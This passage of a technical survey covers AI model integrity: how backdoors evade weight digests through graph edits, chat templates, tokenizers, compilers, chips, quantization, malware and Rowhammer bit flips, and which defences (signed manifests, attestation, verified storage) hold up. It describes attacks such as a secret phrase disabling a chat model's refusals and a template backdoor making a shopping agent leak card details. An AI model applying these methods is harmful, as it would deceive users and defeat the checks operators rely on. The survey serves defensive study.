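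Kaggle's prototype verifies signatures automatically and displays the result on the model's page. This is convenient, but an intruder who controlled the site could display "signed" beside any model. Users can avoid relying on the page by downloading the signature and checking it themselves.

Sigstore's developers designed their library so that AI software such as PyTorch and TensorFlow could sign models automatically when saving them. In the workflows that NVIDIA and Red Hat describe, however, verification is a separate command, and much of the code that Saraf and Balassiano examined simply loaded a model by name. As of late 2026, users can't safely assume that their loading software verifies signatures unless its documentation says so. Companies can enforce the check themselves by allowing a model onto their production servers only if it has a valid signature from an approved developer or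 converter.

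## Backdoors that a parameter hash does not cover

The weights are only one of the things that determine a model's answer. A language model turns a message $x$ into a reply in several steps:

$$\text{reply} = D\big(G_\theta(E(T(x)))\big)$$

A template $T$ puts the message into the layout that the model learned in training. The tokenizer converts this text into tokens ($E$) and the model's output back into text ($D$). Between these two steps, the model computes its output using the weights $\theta$ and the computation graph $G$, which lists the arithmetic operations and their order. An attacker who changes $T$, $E$, $D$ or $G$ can create a backdoor while the digest of the weights stays the same. Attackers can also tamper with the compiler that prepares the model or the chip that runs it.

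### Extra operations in the graph

Some file formats, such as ONNX, store the graph along with the weights, so that a model can run without its original code. Anyone who can write to an ONNX file can add operations to its graph. In *ShadowLogic*, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025), of the AI security company HiddenLayer, added operations that disabled a chat model's refusals whenever a secret phrase appeared in the prompt.

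They calculated a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, much as Yin and colleagues did. They used 100 prompts of each kind and chose the layer where the average internal numbers for the two kinds differed most. They then stored the direction in the graph as a constant and added operations that check for the phrase. If the phrase is present, the graph uses the direction to alter the model's internal numbers. Otherwise, it leaves them unchanged.

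On a standard set of harmful requests, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 62% for Microsoft's Phi-3 mini and from 0% to 70% for Meta's Llama 3.2 3B. Ordinary replies looked the same as before, and replies took about 1.2% (5 milliseconds) longer, too little for a user to notice.

Whether a tensor digest changes depends on how the program collects the tensors. The stored direction is a new tensor, so a program that hashes every tensor in the file would produce a different digest. A program that works through a list of the model's original layers would skip it. Large ONNX models keep their weights in a separate file, and hashing only that file would miss the altered graph.

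Schulz and colleagues propose hashing or signing the full graph, so that any change to the operations or their order causes a mismatch. They also want a public registry of graph hashes for trusted models. A digest of every file in the release would already expose such a change in a copy that is supposed to be identical to the original. A separate graph digest would be most useful for fine-tuned models, whose weights differ from the original's but whose graph is usually the same. The graph digest would still produce some false alarms, because conversion and optimisation software often rearranges a graph for speed.

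Fine-tuning does not reliably remove such a backdoor. Ring and Divyanshu (2025), in *Persistent Backdoors*, asked ChatGPT to add one to a small network that detects people in camera images. A red square in the corner made the network report that nobody was there. They compared it with a backdoor that they had trained into the same network's weights:

| Network | Clean accuracy | "No person" when the square is present |
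|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.77% | 36.16% |
| Backdoor in the graph | 76.77% | 100% |
| The same, after fine-tuning on clean images | 77.43% | 100% |
| Backdoor in the weights | 67.39% | 73.82% |
| The same, after fine-tuning on clean images | 77.32% | 35.68% |

Fine-tuning returned the network with the backdoor in its weights to the original network's error rate, but had no effect on the backdoor in the graph, because training changes the weights and not the operations. The graph backdoor also survived conversion to ONNX and then to TensorRT, NVIDIA's format for fast inference. Schulz and colleagues expect graph backdoors to persist in language models too, but did not test this.

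### Code that runs when a model loads

Many older model files use pickle, a Python format that stores instructions for rebuilding saved objects. Loading the file runs these instructions, which can call any function available to the user's program. Ring and Divyanshu consider both pickle and the Keras library's format inherently unsafe.

An attacker could leave a file's weights unchanged but add an instruction that runs inside the user's program during loading and then overwrites one layer in memory. A tool that extracts and hashes only the weights would still get the right digest.

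A hash of the whole file would reveal the added instruction, but the user has to check the hash before loading the file, because once it is loaded the attacker's code can tamper with the hashing program.

Hugging Face's safetensors format removes this danger from the weight file. A safetensors file contains a header with each tensor's name, shape and number format, followed by the numbers, so there is nothing to execute. The numbers may still contain a backdoor, since every weight edit described earlier could be saved in this format. Some releases also include Python code for an unusual architecture, and the user's software runs that code even if the weights are in safetensors.

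Loading software normally runs such code only with the user's permission. In July 2026 the security company Zafran disclosed ways around this safeguard in diffusers, a Hugging Face library for image generators with about seven million downloads a month. Mascellino (2026) explains in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* that the library checked a model's configuration after one request to the server and loaded the code after another. Someone who changed the configuration in the roughly 0.3 seconds between the requests could run code that the user had not approved. A user who had requested an exact version by its commit identifier should have been safe from this attack, because both requests would have returned the same configuration. Hugging Face had already fixed the flaws in May by moving the check to the loading step.

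### Templates and tokenizers

A chat template is a small program that runs before every reply and labels the parts of a conversation, such as the user's messages and the operator's standing instructions. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026) added fewer than ten lines to the templates of eighteen language models. When the user's message contained a certain everyday phrase, the altered template inserted a hidden instruction before the operator's instructions. Without the phrase, its output was identical to the original template's.

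In one test, the hidden instruction was to give wrong but believable answers. Average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%, and the largest Llama model got only 0.2% right. The wrong answers were hard to recognise. For example, one model replied that Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become a doctor, when his father had wanted him to become a priest. The altered template or the trigger alone changed accuracy by only 1.7 percentage points on average.

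The consequences are worse when the model can take actions. Fogel and colleagues gave an altered template to an agent that shops through a web browser, and the labels on a payment form triggered the backdoor. In all four trials that reached the payment form, the agent sent the customer's card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase as usual. Defences that filter web pages and emails for malicious instructions do not help, because the instruction comes from the template.

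The weights, and therefore their digest, were the same in every test. Fogel and colleagues worked with GGUF, a format that packs quantized weights, tokenizer and template into a single file. Any alteration would change a digest of the whole file, but there is often no digest from the original developer to compare it with, because volunteers make most GGUF versions. Hugging Face's automatic scans did not flag the altered files.

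A user can extract the template and compare it with the one in the developer's own release. Fogel and colleagues recommend this check but consider it impractical on a large scale, because many organisations customise their templates for good reasons. But they also report that the more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026 contained only 3,130 different templates. A platform could probably have reviewers examine each template once and publish a list of approved digests.

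Such a list may work better than judging templates by their appearance. In *BadTemplate*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) put backdoors into templates stored with the tokenizer, and their attacks succeeded up to 100% of the time in tests on nine language models. When they asked a language model to identify the malicious templates, it caught only a small fraction.

The tokenizer is another target. *Training-free Lexical Backdoor Attacks on Language Models* (2023) describes a substitute tokenizer that converts chosen words into the wrong tokens, so the model receives different text from what the user typed. An attacker can also alter the conversion from tokens back into text. In an example from NVIDIA, the model's weights produce the correct answer, "deny", but the altered tokenizer outputs "allow". A program that acts on this output would grant access that the model had denied.

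HiddenLayer's *Tokenizer Tampering* extends this to AI agents, whose output includes commands and web addresses. Holmes (2026) reports in *Tampered Tokenizers* that changing one string in the tokenizer's file can replace a legitimate command with a malicious one or cause the agent to leak passwords. The attack works on models in the safetensors, ONNX and GGUF formats. It affects every appearance of the altered token, so users would soon notice a change to a common word, but a change to a rare token, such as part of one company's web address, could go unnoticed for much longer.

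The tokenizer is usually a small text file, so comparing its digest with the developer's takes a fraction of a second. Another reason to check it, described in Trend Micro's *When Tokenizers Drift*, is that altered tokenizer files can split text into more tokens, which makes the model more expensive to run.

### Compilers and chips

Before a model runs on a phone or in a car, its developer often compiles it into machine code for a particular processor. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) modified TVM, a widely used compiler for AI models, to add a trigger detector during compilation. The attack succeeded 100% of the time, and accuracy on clean inputs did not change.

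The image trigger is a faint 10-by-10-pixel pattern in three colour channels. Each of its 300 values either equals the background colour or differs slightly from it, which allows $2^{300}$ patterns, so a tester will never find the trigger by trial and error. The text trigger is the spacing between seven uses of the word "and". With gaps of up to nine tokens, there are $9^7$, or about 4.8 million, possible spacings, and the chosen one did not occur anywhere in Wikipedia.

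The original model is clean, and its digest matches. The backdoor exists only in the compiled version. When Clifford and colleagues converted the machine code back into readable form, they found that the backdoor had added about 600 lines to a function of 12,000 lines. They doubt that anyone would find it without knowing what to look for. A signature may not help either, because an honest developer could unknowingly use an infected compiler and sign its output.

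The developer therefore needs a digest of the compiler as well as of the model. As with quantization, a second party can repeat the compilation and compare digests if the compiler always produces the same output. The second party has to get the compiler from an independent source, because two copies of the same infected compiler would produce the same backdoor. Clifford and colleagues urge users with safety-critical models to reject both precompiled models and proprietary compilers that nobody can verify.

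A dishonest chip manufacturer can split the backdoor between the weights and the hardware. In *HAMLOCK*, Amgain, Lobo and colleagues (2025) changed the weights of at most three neurons in an image classifier so that these neurons produced unusually high values when the trigger was present. On an ordinary computer, at most 0.6% of triggered images received the attacker's label. The manufacturer's chip contains one small circuit that detects the high values and another that raises the score of that label. On a simulated chip, the attack succeeded every time with one altered neuron and 93% to 100% of the time with three.

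The edit changes the digest of the weights, but the customer may never see the mismatch. If the manufacturer alters a model that the customer supplied, the customer would have to read the weights back from the finished chip to check their digest, which Amgain and colleagues consider practically impossible. If the customer downloaded a model that the attacker had already altered, the published digest was computed from the altered version. A matching digest also would not show whether the chip's circuits had been altered.

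The circuits are hard to detect. They increased the chip's area by at most 0.1%, which is within normal manufacturing variation, and Amgain and colleagues judged existing chip tests impractical for finding them. One of the researchers, Swarup Bhunia, was more hopeful in an interview for Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*, where he recommended looking for malicious circuits on the manufactured chip and monitoring the model's internal behaviour during use. The attack requires control over the design or manufacture of a specialised chip, and the researchers excluded general-purpose processors and graphics cards, so it is a lesser concern for most people who download a model.

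### Harmless until someone converts the file

Quantization rounds weights to a limited set of values, so many different models become identical once they are quantized. With a step size of $s$, simple rounding replaces a weight $w$ with

$$\hat{w} = s \cdot \text{round}(w/s)$$

If $s$ is 0.1, weights of 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. A publisher can use this freedom to release a model that behaves well at full precision and badly after quantization. Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, describe three stages:

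1. The publisher trains the unwanted behaviour into a model.
2. For each weight, the publisher calculates the range of values that would round to the same number.
3. The publisher trains the model on clean examples until it behaves well again, moving any weight that leaves its range back to the nearest edge.

A weight might move from 0.34 in the first stage to 0.26 in the third. Many such changes together hide the behaviour, but rounding undoes all of them.

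Dardini and colleagues tested this on two models that translate English into Ukrainian, using artificial military messages. In their tests, the altered models never confused friendly and hostile forces before quantization. Afterwards, the models swapped the two in up to 85% of the relevant translations. The effect depended on the quantization method as well as the number of bits, so the attack may fail if the publisher wrongly guesses which method the user will choose. The artificial messages were more uniform than real ones, which may have made the swap easier to learn.

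GGUF files, the most popular quantized files, have the same weakness. GGUF's usual methods adjust the step size to the weights, which makes the exact ranges too hard to calculate. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) used approximate ranges instead in *Mind the Gap*, and their attack worked on three language models and nine types of GGUF quantization. In their test of insecure code generation, the quantized and full-precision versions differed by up to 88.7 percentage points.

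In these language models, quantization activates the behaviour without a trigger in the user's text, so a tester who examines the quantized version has a fair chance of noticing it. A backdoor in an image classifier can combine quantization with an ordinary trigger, which makes it harder to find. In *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021), the success rate of such an attack on CIFAR-10 rose from 9–29% at full precision to 96–100% after quantization to four bits.

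This attack is useful to a dishonest publisher, who supplies both the model and a reference digest that matches it. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) identifies the attackers as the providers of the full-precision model. An interceptor who replaced an honest publisher's file with such a model would have to change the weights, so the file would no longer match the full-precision digest, no matter how well the model behaved.

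Repeating the quantization can expose a dishonest converter, but it does not help here. Two honest converters using the same method would produce the same harmful model, and their matching digests would show only that both followed the procedure. Dardini and colleagues conclude that testers need to examine the version people will use.

Compilation can also activate a hidden backdoor, even if nobody has tampered with the compiler. Compilers reorder calculations to save time, which changes the results slightly because computers round at every step. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports changes of less than one part in a million and describes models built to amplify them when a trigger is present. Across six models and three unmodified compilers, the trigger had no effect before compilation and worked every time afterwards. This is also an attack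 by the publisher, because it requires a specially prepared model.

### What a manifest must include

The user's software has to reject any file that a release's signed manifest does not list, or an attacker could add a script without touching anything else. Adapters need the same treatment: as *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out, a malicious adapter can change a model's behaviour while the base weights stay the same. A manifest cannot expose a dishonest publisher or a malicious chip, but it can cover the rest if it includes digests of:

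- all weight files and adapters
- the computation graph, or the code that defines the architecture
- any other code that runs when the model loads
- the tokenizer's files
- the chat template and any built-in instructions, listed separately if they are inside a larger file such as a GGUF
- the configuration files, which set the number formats and may tell the software to load further code
- each quantized or compiled version that the publisher offers
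- the converter and compiler that produced those versions, with their version numbers and settings

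## Malware that loads weights other than those checked

Even a complete manifest covers only the files that the user checked. After the check, malware on the user's machine can make the program that runs the model load different weights (load-time substitution), or it can change the weights once they are in memory.

### Three copies of the same weights

Suppose a company checks a 140 GB model every morning before it starts its server:

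| Time | Event | Copy of the weights in use |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | A checking program reads and hashes the file | The checking program's own copy |
| 9:01 | The digest matches, and the checking program closes | None |
| 9:05 | The model program reads the file again | A new copy in main memory |
| 9:06 | The model program sends the weights to a graphics processor | A further copy in the processor's memory |
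| 9:07 onwards | The processor answers requests | The copy in the processor's memory |

The checking program computed the digest from the bytes it read at 9:00, but the model program answers from a copy made six minutes later. Malware could replace the file at 9:03 and put the original back at 9:10. It could also leave the file alone and alter the data as the model program loads it at 9:05, or alter the weights in memory that afternoon. In each case, the digest would still match if the company hashed the file again in the evening.

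### A payload prepared in advance

Qi and colleagues altered weights during loading on both Windows and Linux. Their code intercepted the model program's request for its weights file and wrote the subnet replacement detector into the data before the program received it, without changing the file on disk.

The detector works in any model of a given architecture, so the malware only had to carry a fixed payload, much smaller than the victim's model, which it did not have to analyse. In a remote version of the attack, the attacker first exploits a flaw in outdated software to run code on the victim's machine, then proceeds in the same way.

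Qi and colleagues argue that such a payload could spread with ordinary malware, for instance inside a free video downloader. They expect antivirus software to overlook it because model files usually don't count as important. This is a prediction, since they demonstrated the attack only in the laboratory. The malicious code also has to be stored somewhere. In their earlier test of substitution during loading, it was in an extra software library on the server. Checking the server's software might have revealed that library, but checking the weights would not have.

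### Changing a model that is already running

In *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Costales, Mao and colleagues changed a model's weights in the memory of a running program. Their attacker needs administrator rights on the victim's machine and must know the model's weights, which the researchers suggest extracting from another copy of the same product. The attacker then retrains only the weights that most influence the backdoor, because sending a whole new model to the victim's machine might alert network-monitoring software.

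One of their targets was a CIFAR-10 image classifier with 45.9 million weights. Changing 1,000 weights (0.002%) scattered across four layers made the network label 92.8% of triggered images as dogs, while accuracy on clean images fell from 95.0% to 92.2%. When the researchers instead changed one unbroken block of 250 weights in each layer, the malware needed only four writes to memory, but the attack worked on 90.8% of triggered images and clean accuracy was 91.0%.

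Costales and colleagues changed 100 of the 2.1 million weights in a network that steers a car, and the altered network turned right on 99.7% of images with the trigger. That figure somewhat overstates the attack's effect, because they counted any angle within 30 degrees of their target as a success, and the unaltered network already met that standard on 33% of the images.

A change in memory disappears when the program stops. An investigator who restarts the server and hashes the model file will find nothing wrong, even if the model misbehaved an hour earlier.

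### How much the malware controls

Whether a digest check still works depends on what the malware can reach:

| The malware can | Hashing the file before loading | Hashing the copy that the program loads |
|---|---|---|
| Write to the model file | Works if the file does not change afterwards | Works |
| Interfere with the loading program | Fails | Works only if the malware cannot reach the hashing code or change the weights later |
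| Control the operating system | Fails | Fails |

Malware is easiest to detect when it can change only the model file, and not the reference digest or the publisher's public key.

Malware that interferes with the loading program defeats a separate checking program, because the checking program reads the clean file. If the loading program hashes the data it has received, the altered weights produce a mismatch. But malware running inside the loading program could alter the weights after the check, or make the comparison always succeed.

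Malware that controls the operating system can give one file to the checking program and another to the model program, or falsify the result of the check. To get around this, the owner could start the machine from a clean system on a separate disk and hash the files from there. This would reveal an altered model file. But if the malware leaves that file clean and substitutes other weights when the model loads, the owner would also have to check the installed software to detect it.

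### Hashing the copy that the program uses

The simplest defence is to hash the weights during loading, from the copy that the model will use. The program must not read them from the disk again afterwards, but some software does, because it loads parts of a large file only when it needs them. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) deals with this problem for training data, using a rule that also makes sense for weights. It hashes data once if the data stays in protected memory, but at every use if the data stays on a disk that an attacker might control.

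*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) hashes the weights in the graphics processor's own memory, the copy the processor will use to compute its answers. This also works when the weights go directly from disk to the graphics processor, bypassing main memory. The publisher signs digests calculated the same way, either for the whole model or for each layer.

Hashing on the graphics processor is also faster. Gan and Ghodsi report that an ordinary processor took up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, which has about 1.6 billion weights. That is about 250 MB per second at four bytes per weight. Their method was up to 269 times faster than their baseline, which ran on an ordinary processor.

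The user still has to trust the operating system, the hashing program and the graphics processor's driver. Gan and Ghodsi assume that the verifying machine is secure and that any tampering happens before the weights reach the graphics processor. Their check would catch weights altered during loading if the malware did not alter the hashing code. It would miss a later change like the one Costales and colleagues made, unless the program repeated the check while the model ran.

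### Storage that the operating system verifies

An operating system can check each piece of a file when a program reads it. Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs AI models for customers, does this by putting each model on a read-only disk image with a hash tree, which has a digest for every 4 KB block. When the model program reads a block, the operating system hashes it, follows the tree to the root, and returns an error if the root does not match. The model program needs no changes. Android phones have protected their system files this way since 2013.

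Each 4,096-byte block needs a 32-byte digest, so the tree adds about 0.8% to the size of the image, or 1.1 GB for a 140 GB model. Loading from a fast disk takes about 80% longer, so a model that normally loads in 70 seconds would need just over two minutes. Once the model is in the graphics processor's memory, it runs at full speed.

Tinfoil chose this method over a single signature check after download because whoever controls the host machine could change the disk's contents after that check.

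The user has to trust the operating system's core, which does the checking, and the source of the root digest. The check ends when the operating system hands the data to the model program, so the substitution that Qi and colleagues demonstrated could still work, because their code altered the weights inside that program. The program and its libraries therefore need the same protection as the model. Cohere, an AI company, describes a deployment in which the whole system disk is read-only and verified, and only approved programs can run.

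### Measured boot and remote attestation

Malware that controls the operating system can turn off verified storage, so someone outside the machine has to establish which operating system it started. Measured boot records this. Each piece of software hashes the next piece before starting it, and a security chip adds the digest to a running total:

$$m_i = H(m_{i-1} \,|\, H(c_i))$$

Here $c_i$ is the $i$-th piece of software and $m_i$ is the total after it. Software can add to the total but cannot set it to a chosen value, so malware that loads later cannot erase an earlier entry.

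In remote attestation, a user on another machine sends the chip a random number, and the chip returns a signed report containing that number and the total. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old report. The user then compares the total with the value expected from approved software.

The record covers the machine's start-up, but the weights normally load later. Tinfoil solves this by putting the model's root digest in the operating system's start-up settings, which the record includes. Before the system reads any weights, the signed report already shows which ones it will accept. For a public model, anyone can download the same version, calculate its root digest and compare it with the one in the report.

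Attestation takes little computing time but a lot of administration, because every legitimate update changes the expected value. Users also need a way to connect that value to source code they can inspect. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) recommends a build process that always gives the same output, so that several parties can build the software and compare digests. Everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer, the first software that runs, and the secrecy of the signing key.

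A correct report does not rule out later tampering. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) points out that measurements taken at launch are of limited use for a full system, which loads drivers and other programs as it runs. *EnclaveX* (2026) adds a module that measures AI programs when they run. But malware can exploit a flaw in an approved program and overwrite weights in its memory without changing any of these measurements.

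A user can also receive a genuine report from one machine and answers from another. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (July 2026) reported on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. The researchers examined seven ways of tying the report to the encrypted connection, and none prevented an attacker from diverting the connection to a compromised machine. The flaw affected Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp. Such an attacker could answer from a backdoored model after the user had verified a clean one.

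### Protected execution

Attestation alone does not stop the host machine from changing memory after the report. On a cloud server, the customer's system usually runs in a virtual machine under a hypervisor, the host software that divides the hardware among customers. Whoever controls an ordinary hypervisor can alter the weights in any customer's memory.

Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP are processor features meant to prevent this. The guide *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) explains that the hardware encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor cannot access, detects tampering by the hypervisor, and signs attestation reports. NVIDIA's recent graphics processors extend the protection to their own memory and to the link with the main processor. According to *C8s* (2026), a protected graphics processor must be paired with a protected main processor, which anchors the attestation.

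The graphics processor's report covers its firmware and settings, so the user needs a separate digest of the weights. Chantasantitam and colleagues hash the model inside the protected virtual machine and put the digest into Intel's signed report, along with the evidence from the graphics processor. This added less than 11% to the running time of common operations. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes hashing on the graphics processor and combining the result with Intel's attestation.

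Protection can slow a model very little. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same models with and without it on one server. With well-chosen settings, the protected models answered about 1–3% fewer requests in a given time, but with standard software the loss reached 30–40%. Weights travelled to each graphics processor at about 10 GB per second, so loading a 140 GB model would take about 14 seconds. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports similar slowdowns for Llama models, under 7% for one with 8 billion weights and almost none for one with 70 billion.

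The security promises have held up less well. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), *StackWarp* (2026), *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) and *Mior* (2026) describe attacks that broke them. *Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News) describes the access that the last three attacks require.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
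| Chuang and colleagues | Physical access, control of the host's software, equipment costing under $1,000 | Sign false Intel reports |
| *StackWarp* | Control of the host's software | Run code inside a protected AMD virtual machine |
| De Meulemeester and colleagues | Brief physical access, control of the host's software, a circuit board costing under $200 | Make protected machines reuse old data, and forge Intel reports |
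| *Mior* | Control of the hypervisor and the server's start-up firmware | Read and change protected AMD memory, and forge AMD reports |

A dishonest host that can forge attestation reports could send a customer the digest of the clean model while running a backdoored one. Chuang and colleagues came close to this when they took an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine and presented an NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own. Their programs then passed attestation while running without any protection.

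The circuit board that De Meulemeester and colleagues built exploits a gap in the memory encryption. The processor can check that data decrypts correctly, but not that it is the latest version. The board silently discards some writes, so the processor keeps reading the old contents.

Some of these weaknesses will last for years. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot repair the memory encryption in current processors with an update. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix because SEV-SNP was never meant to resist physical attacks. Customers can instead require proof that the server is in a secure data centre, or accept reports only from specific processors known to be in one. Both measures again require some trust in the operator, which protected execution was supposed to make unnecessary.

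*Mior* needs no physical access, so malware that has taken over a host could use it. AMD has issued part of the fix, but in November 2026 The Hacker News reported that server makers would not receive the rest until December. Users should therefore check that a report comes from a machine with current firmware. SecurityWeek considers real attacks using *StackWarp* unlikely.

Protected execution also does not stop malware inside the virtual machine. If the model server has a flaw that lets an outsider run code, that code can reach the weights just as it could on an ordinary computer. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore advise running as little of other companies' software as possible inside the protected environment.

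## Bit flips in memory while the model runs

An attacker can sometimes change a model's weights in memory without breaking into the model program or the operating system. The method, Rowhammer, exploits a physical weakness in memory chips that lets a program change individual bits in another program's memory by reading only its own. Researchers have used it to put backdoors into image classifiers, in one case by changing a single bit.

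### How one program disturbs another's memory

A computer's main memory stores each bit as an electrical charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. The charge slowly leaks, so the computer refreshes every row, typically every 64 milliseconds. The electrical activity from reading a row slightly speeds up the leakage in nearby rows. If a program reads a row often enough between two refreshes, a cell in a neighbouring row can lose so much charge that its bit changes.

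The attacker's program reads rows of memory that it has permission to read, so the operating system's rule against programs writing to each other's memory does not stop the attack. The damage happens inside the chip, where the operating system cannot detect it.

Memory has become easier to disturb as manufacturers have packed the cells closer together. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites tests in which a flip needed 139,000 accesses in DDR3 memory but 10,000 in its successor, DDR4. Manufacturers added circuits that detect heavily used rows and refresh their neighbours early, but researchers have repeatedly found ways around them.

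A backdoor requires much more than a random error. The attacker's program has to run on the same physical machine as the model, and the attacker has to know the model's weights to work out which bit to change. The memory needs a cell that flips in the right direction, and the attacker has to get the operating system to store the chosen weight there. Someone then has to give the model an input that contains the trigger.

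*Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the ONEFLIP attack, rates the practical risk as low because many companies keep their models confidential and an attacker may struggle to get onto the same machine as the model. However, confidentiality doesn't protect a service that runs a public model.

### What one bit can do to a weight

Computers store a 32-bit weight in three parts: a sign bit $s$, an eight-bit exponent field $e$, and 23 bits for a fraction $m$ between 0 and 1. Together they give the value

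$$w = (-1)^s \times 2^{e-127} \times (1 + m)$$

The weight 0.00586 has an exponent field of 119 and a fraction of 0.5, because $2^{-8} \times 1.5$ is about 0.00586. In binary, 119 is 01110111. Changing the second 0 to a 1 adds 8 and gives 01111111, or 127. The weight becomes $2^0 \times 1.5 = 1.5$, which is 256 times as large.

Other flips in the same weight have very different effects:

| Bit that flips | New weight |
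|---|---|
| Sign bit | −0.00586 |
| Largest bit of the fraction | 0.00391 |
| Exponent bit worth 8 | 1.5 |
| Exponent bit worth 128 | About $2 \times 10^{36}$ |

The first two changes are too small for a backdoor. The last usually ruins the model, because a weight that large overwhelms all the others on almost every input. An attacker who can flip only one bit needs a change between these extremes.

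### Choosing the weight before the trigger

ONEFLIP changes a weight in the last layer of an image classifier, where each weight connects one neuron to the score of one class. The attacker looks for positive weights whose exponent field begins with 0 and contains exactly one other 0. Flipping that other 0 produces an exponent field of 127, so the new weight lies between 1 and 2. Nearly all the weights in a trained network lie between −1 and 1, and most are much closer to zero, so the altered weight is unusually large.

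Li and colleagues found 789 suitable weights among the 5,120 in the last layer of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with at least 69 for every class. The attacker flips each candidate in a private copy of the model and discards any whose flip noticeably reduces accuracy on a small set of clean images.

Only then does the attacker design the trigger. It is a faint pattern, calculated to make the neuron at the other end of the chosen weight output a very large number. Suppose that the pattern raises this output from 0.1 to 10. The neuron's contribution to the target class's score is its output multiplied by the weight:

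| | Original weight (0.00586) | Flipped weight (1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Image without the trigger (output 0.1) | 0.0006 | 0.15 |
| Image with the trigger (output 10) | 0.06 | 15 |

The trigger and the flip together add enough to change the answer, but neither does alone. The trigger also strengthens the neuron's effect on the other classes, but much less, because the neuron's weights to those classes are smaller.

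On CIFAR-10, the trigger alone led the unaltered network to choose the target class for 14.26% of images. The flip alone led it to do so for 10.24%, about what guessing would give. With both, the attack succeeded on 99.96% of images, and accuracy on clean images fell by only 0.01 percentage points from 87.45%. The attack succeeded on 99.35% of images with a road-sign classifier, which lost 0.16 points of accuracy, and on 99.33% with a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, which lost almost no accuracy. Preparing the attack took 24 minutes for the CIFAR-10 network and three days for the transformer.

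With ONEFLIP, the attacker can't freely choose what the trigger looks like, because the pattern has to suit the neuron, so a yellow Post-it would probably not work. The researchers added their faint triggers to image files, and a camera might not capture them well enough to set off the backdoor.

### From 84 flips to one

The first attack of this kind, *TBT* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019), needed many more flips. The attacker finds the neurons that most influence the target class and designs a trigger that makes them output large values. The attacker then retrains a copy of the last-layer weights that connect these neurons to the target class, and compares the old and new weights bit by bit to find which bits to flip.

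*ProFlip* (Chen et al., 2021) reduced the number of flips with a step-by-step search. The ONEFLIP group also found SOLEFLIP, a one-bit attack on quantized models, described in *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (Li, Luo and Zeng, 2025).

| Attack | Weights | Bits to flip | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TBT | 8-bit | 84 | 92% |
| ProFlip | Quantized | 12 | Over 94% |
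| ONEFLIP | 32-bit | 1 | 99.96% |
| SOLEFLIP | Quantized | 1 | 98.9% on average |

The first three results are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and the last is an average over several networks and datasets. When Li and colleagues adapted TBT to 32-bit weights, it needed about 2,000 flips.

SOLEFLIP's result is surprising because quantized weights have no exponent, so a single bit flip cannot make one enormous. An 8-bit weight is a whole number from −128 to 127 multiplied by a fixed step size, and one flip changes it by at most 128 steps. The attack caused no loss of clean accuracy on average.

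Reducing the number of flips matters because vulnerable cells are rare. An operating system divides memory into pages of 4,096 bytes, or 32,768 bits, and can store any page of the model in any free page of memory. The attacker therefore needs a memory page with a vulnerable cell in the same position as the target bit in its page. On two test machines, Li and colleagues found 22,918 vulnerable cells, about half of which changed from 0 to 1.

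Suppose a machine has 6,000 cells that change from 0 to 1, spread evenly over the 32,768 positions. The chance that at least one matches a given target bit is

$$1 - e^{-6000/32768} \approx 0.17$$

If an attack needs 12 particular bits on 12 different pages, and each has this chance of a match, the chance of matching them all is about one in two billion. An attacker who needs only one bit, and can choose among 20 suitable weights at different positions, has a 97% chance of finding a match. The comparison is rough because real attacks can adjust their choice of bits to the memory, but it explains why researchers worked so hard to reduce the number of flips from 12 to one.

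### Bits that the attacker did not mean to flip

The success rates for ONEFLIP are for models in which exactly one bit changed. Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) object in *ROBBIN* that this rarely happens in real memory, because hammering a row also flips other vulnerable cells in the neighbouring row, any of which may hold part of an important weight. The vulnerable positions vary from chip to chip, even among identical chips from one manufacturer, so an attack that works on one machine may fail on the next.

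To test this, they ran ONEFLIP on three DDR4 memory modules. One target was a VGG-16 network that classified 93.34% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly before the attack:

| Memory module | Pages with vulnerable cells | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.1% | 77.3% | 75.2% |
| B | 36.7% | 85.6% | 52.5% |
| C | 60.9% | 70.1% | 66.7% |

The owner of any of these networks would soon notice a problem. ONEFLIP did better on a smaller network, ResNet-20, with memory module A. With module C, its success rate on ResNet-20 was 66.7%, and clean accuracy fell from about 90% to 64.2%.

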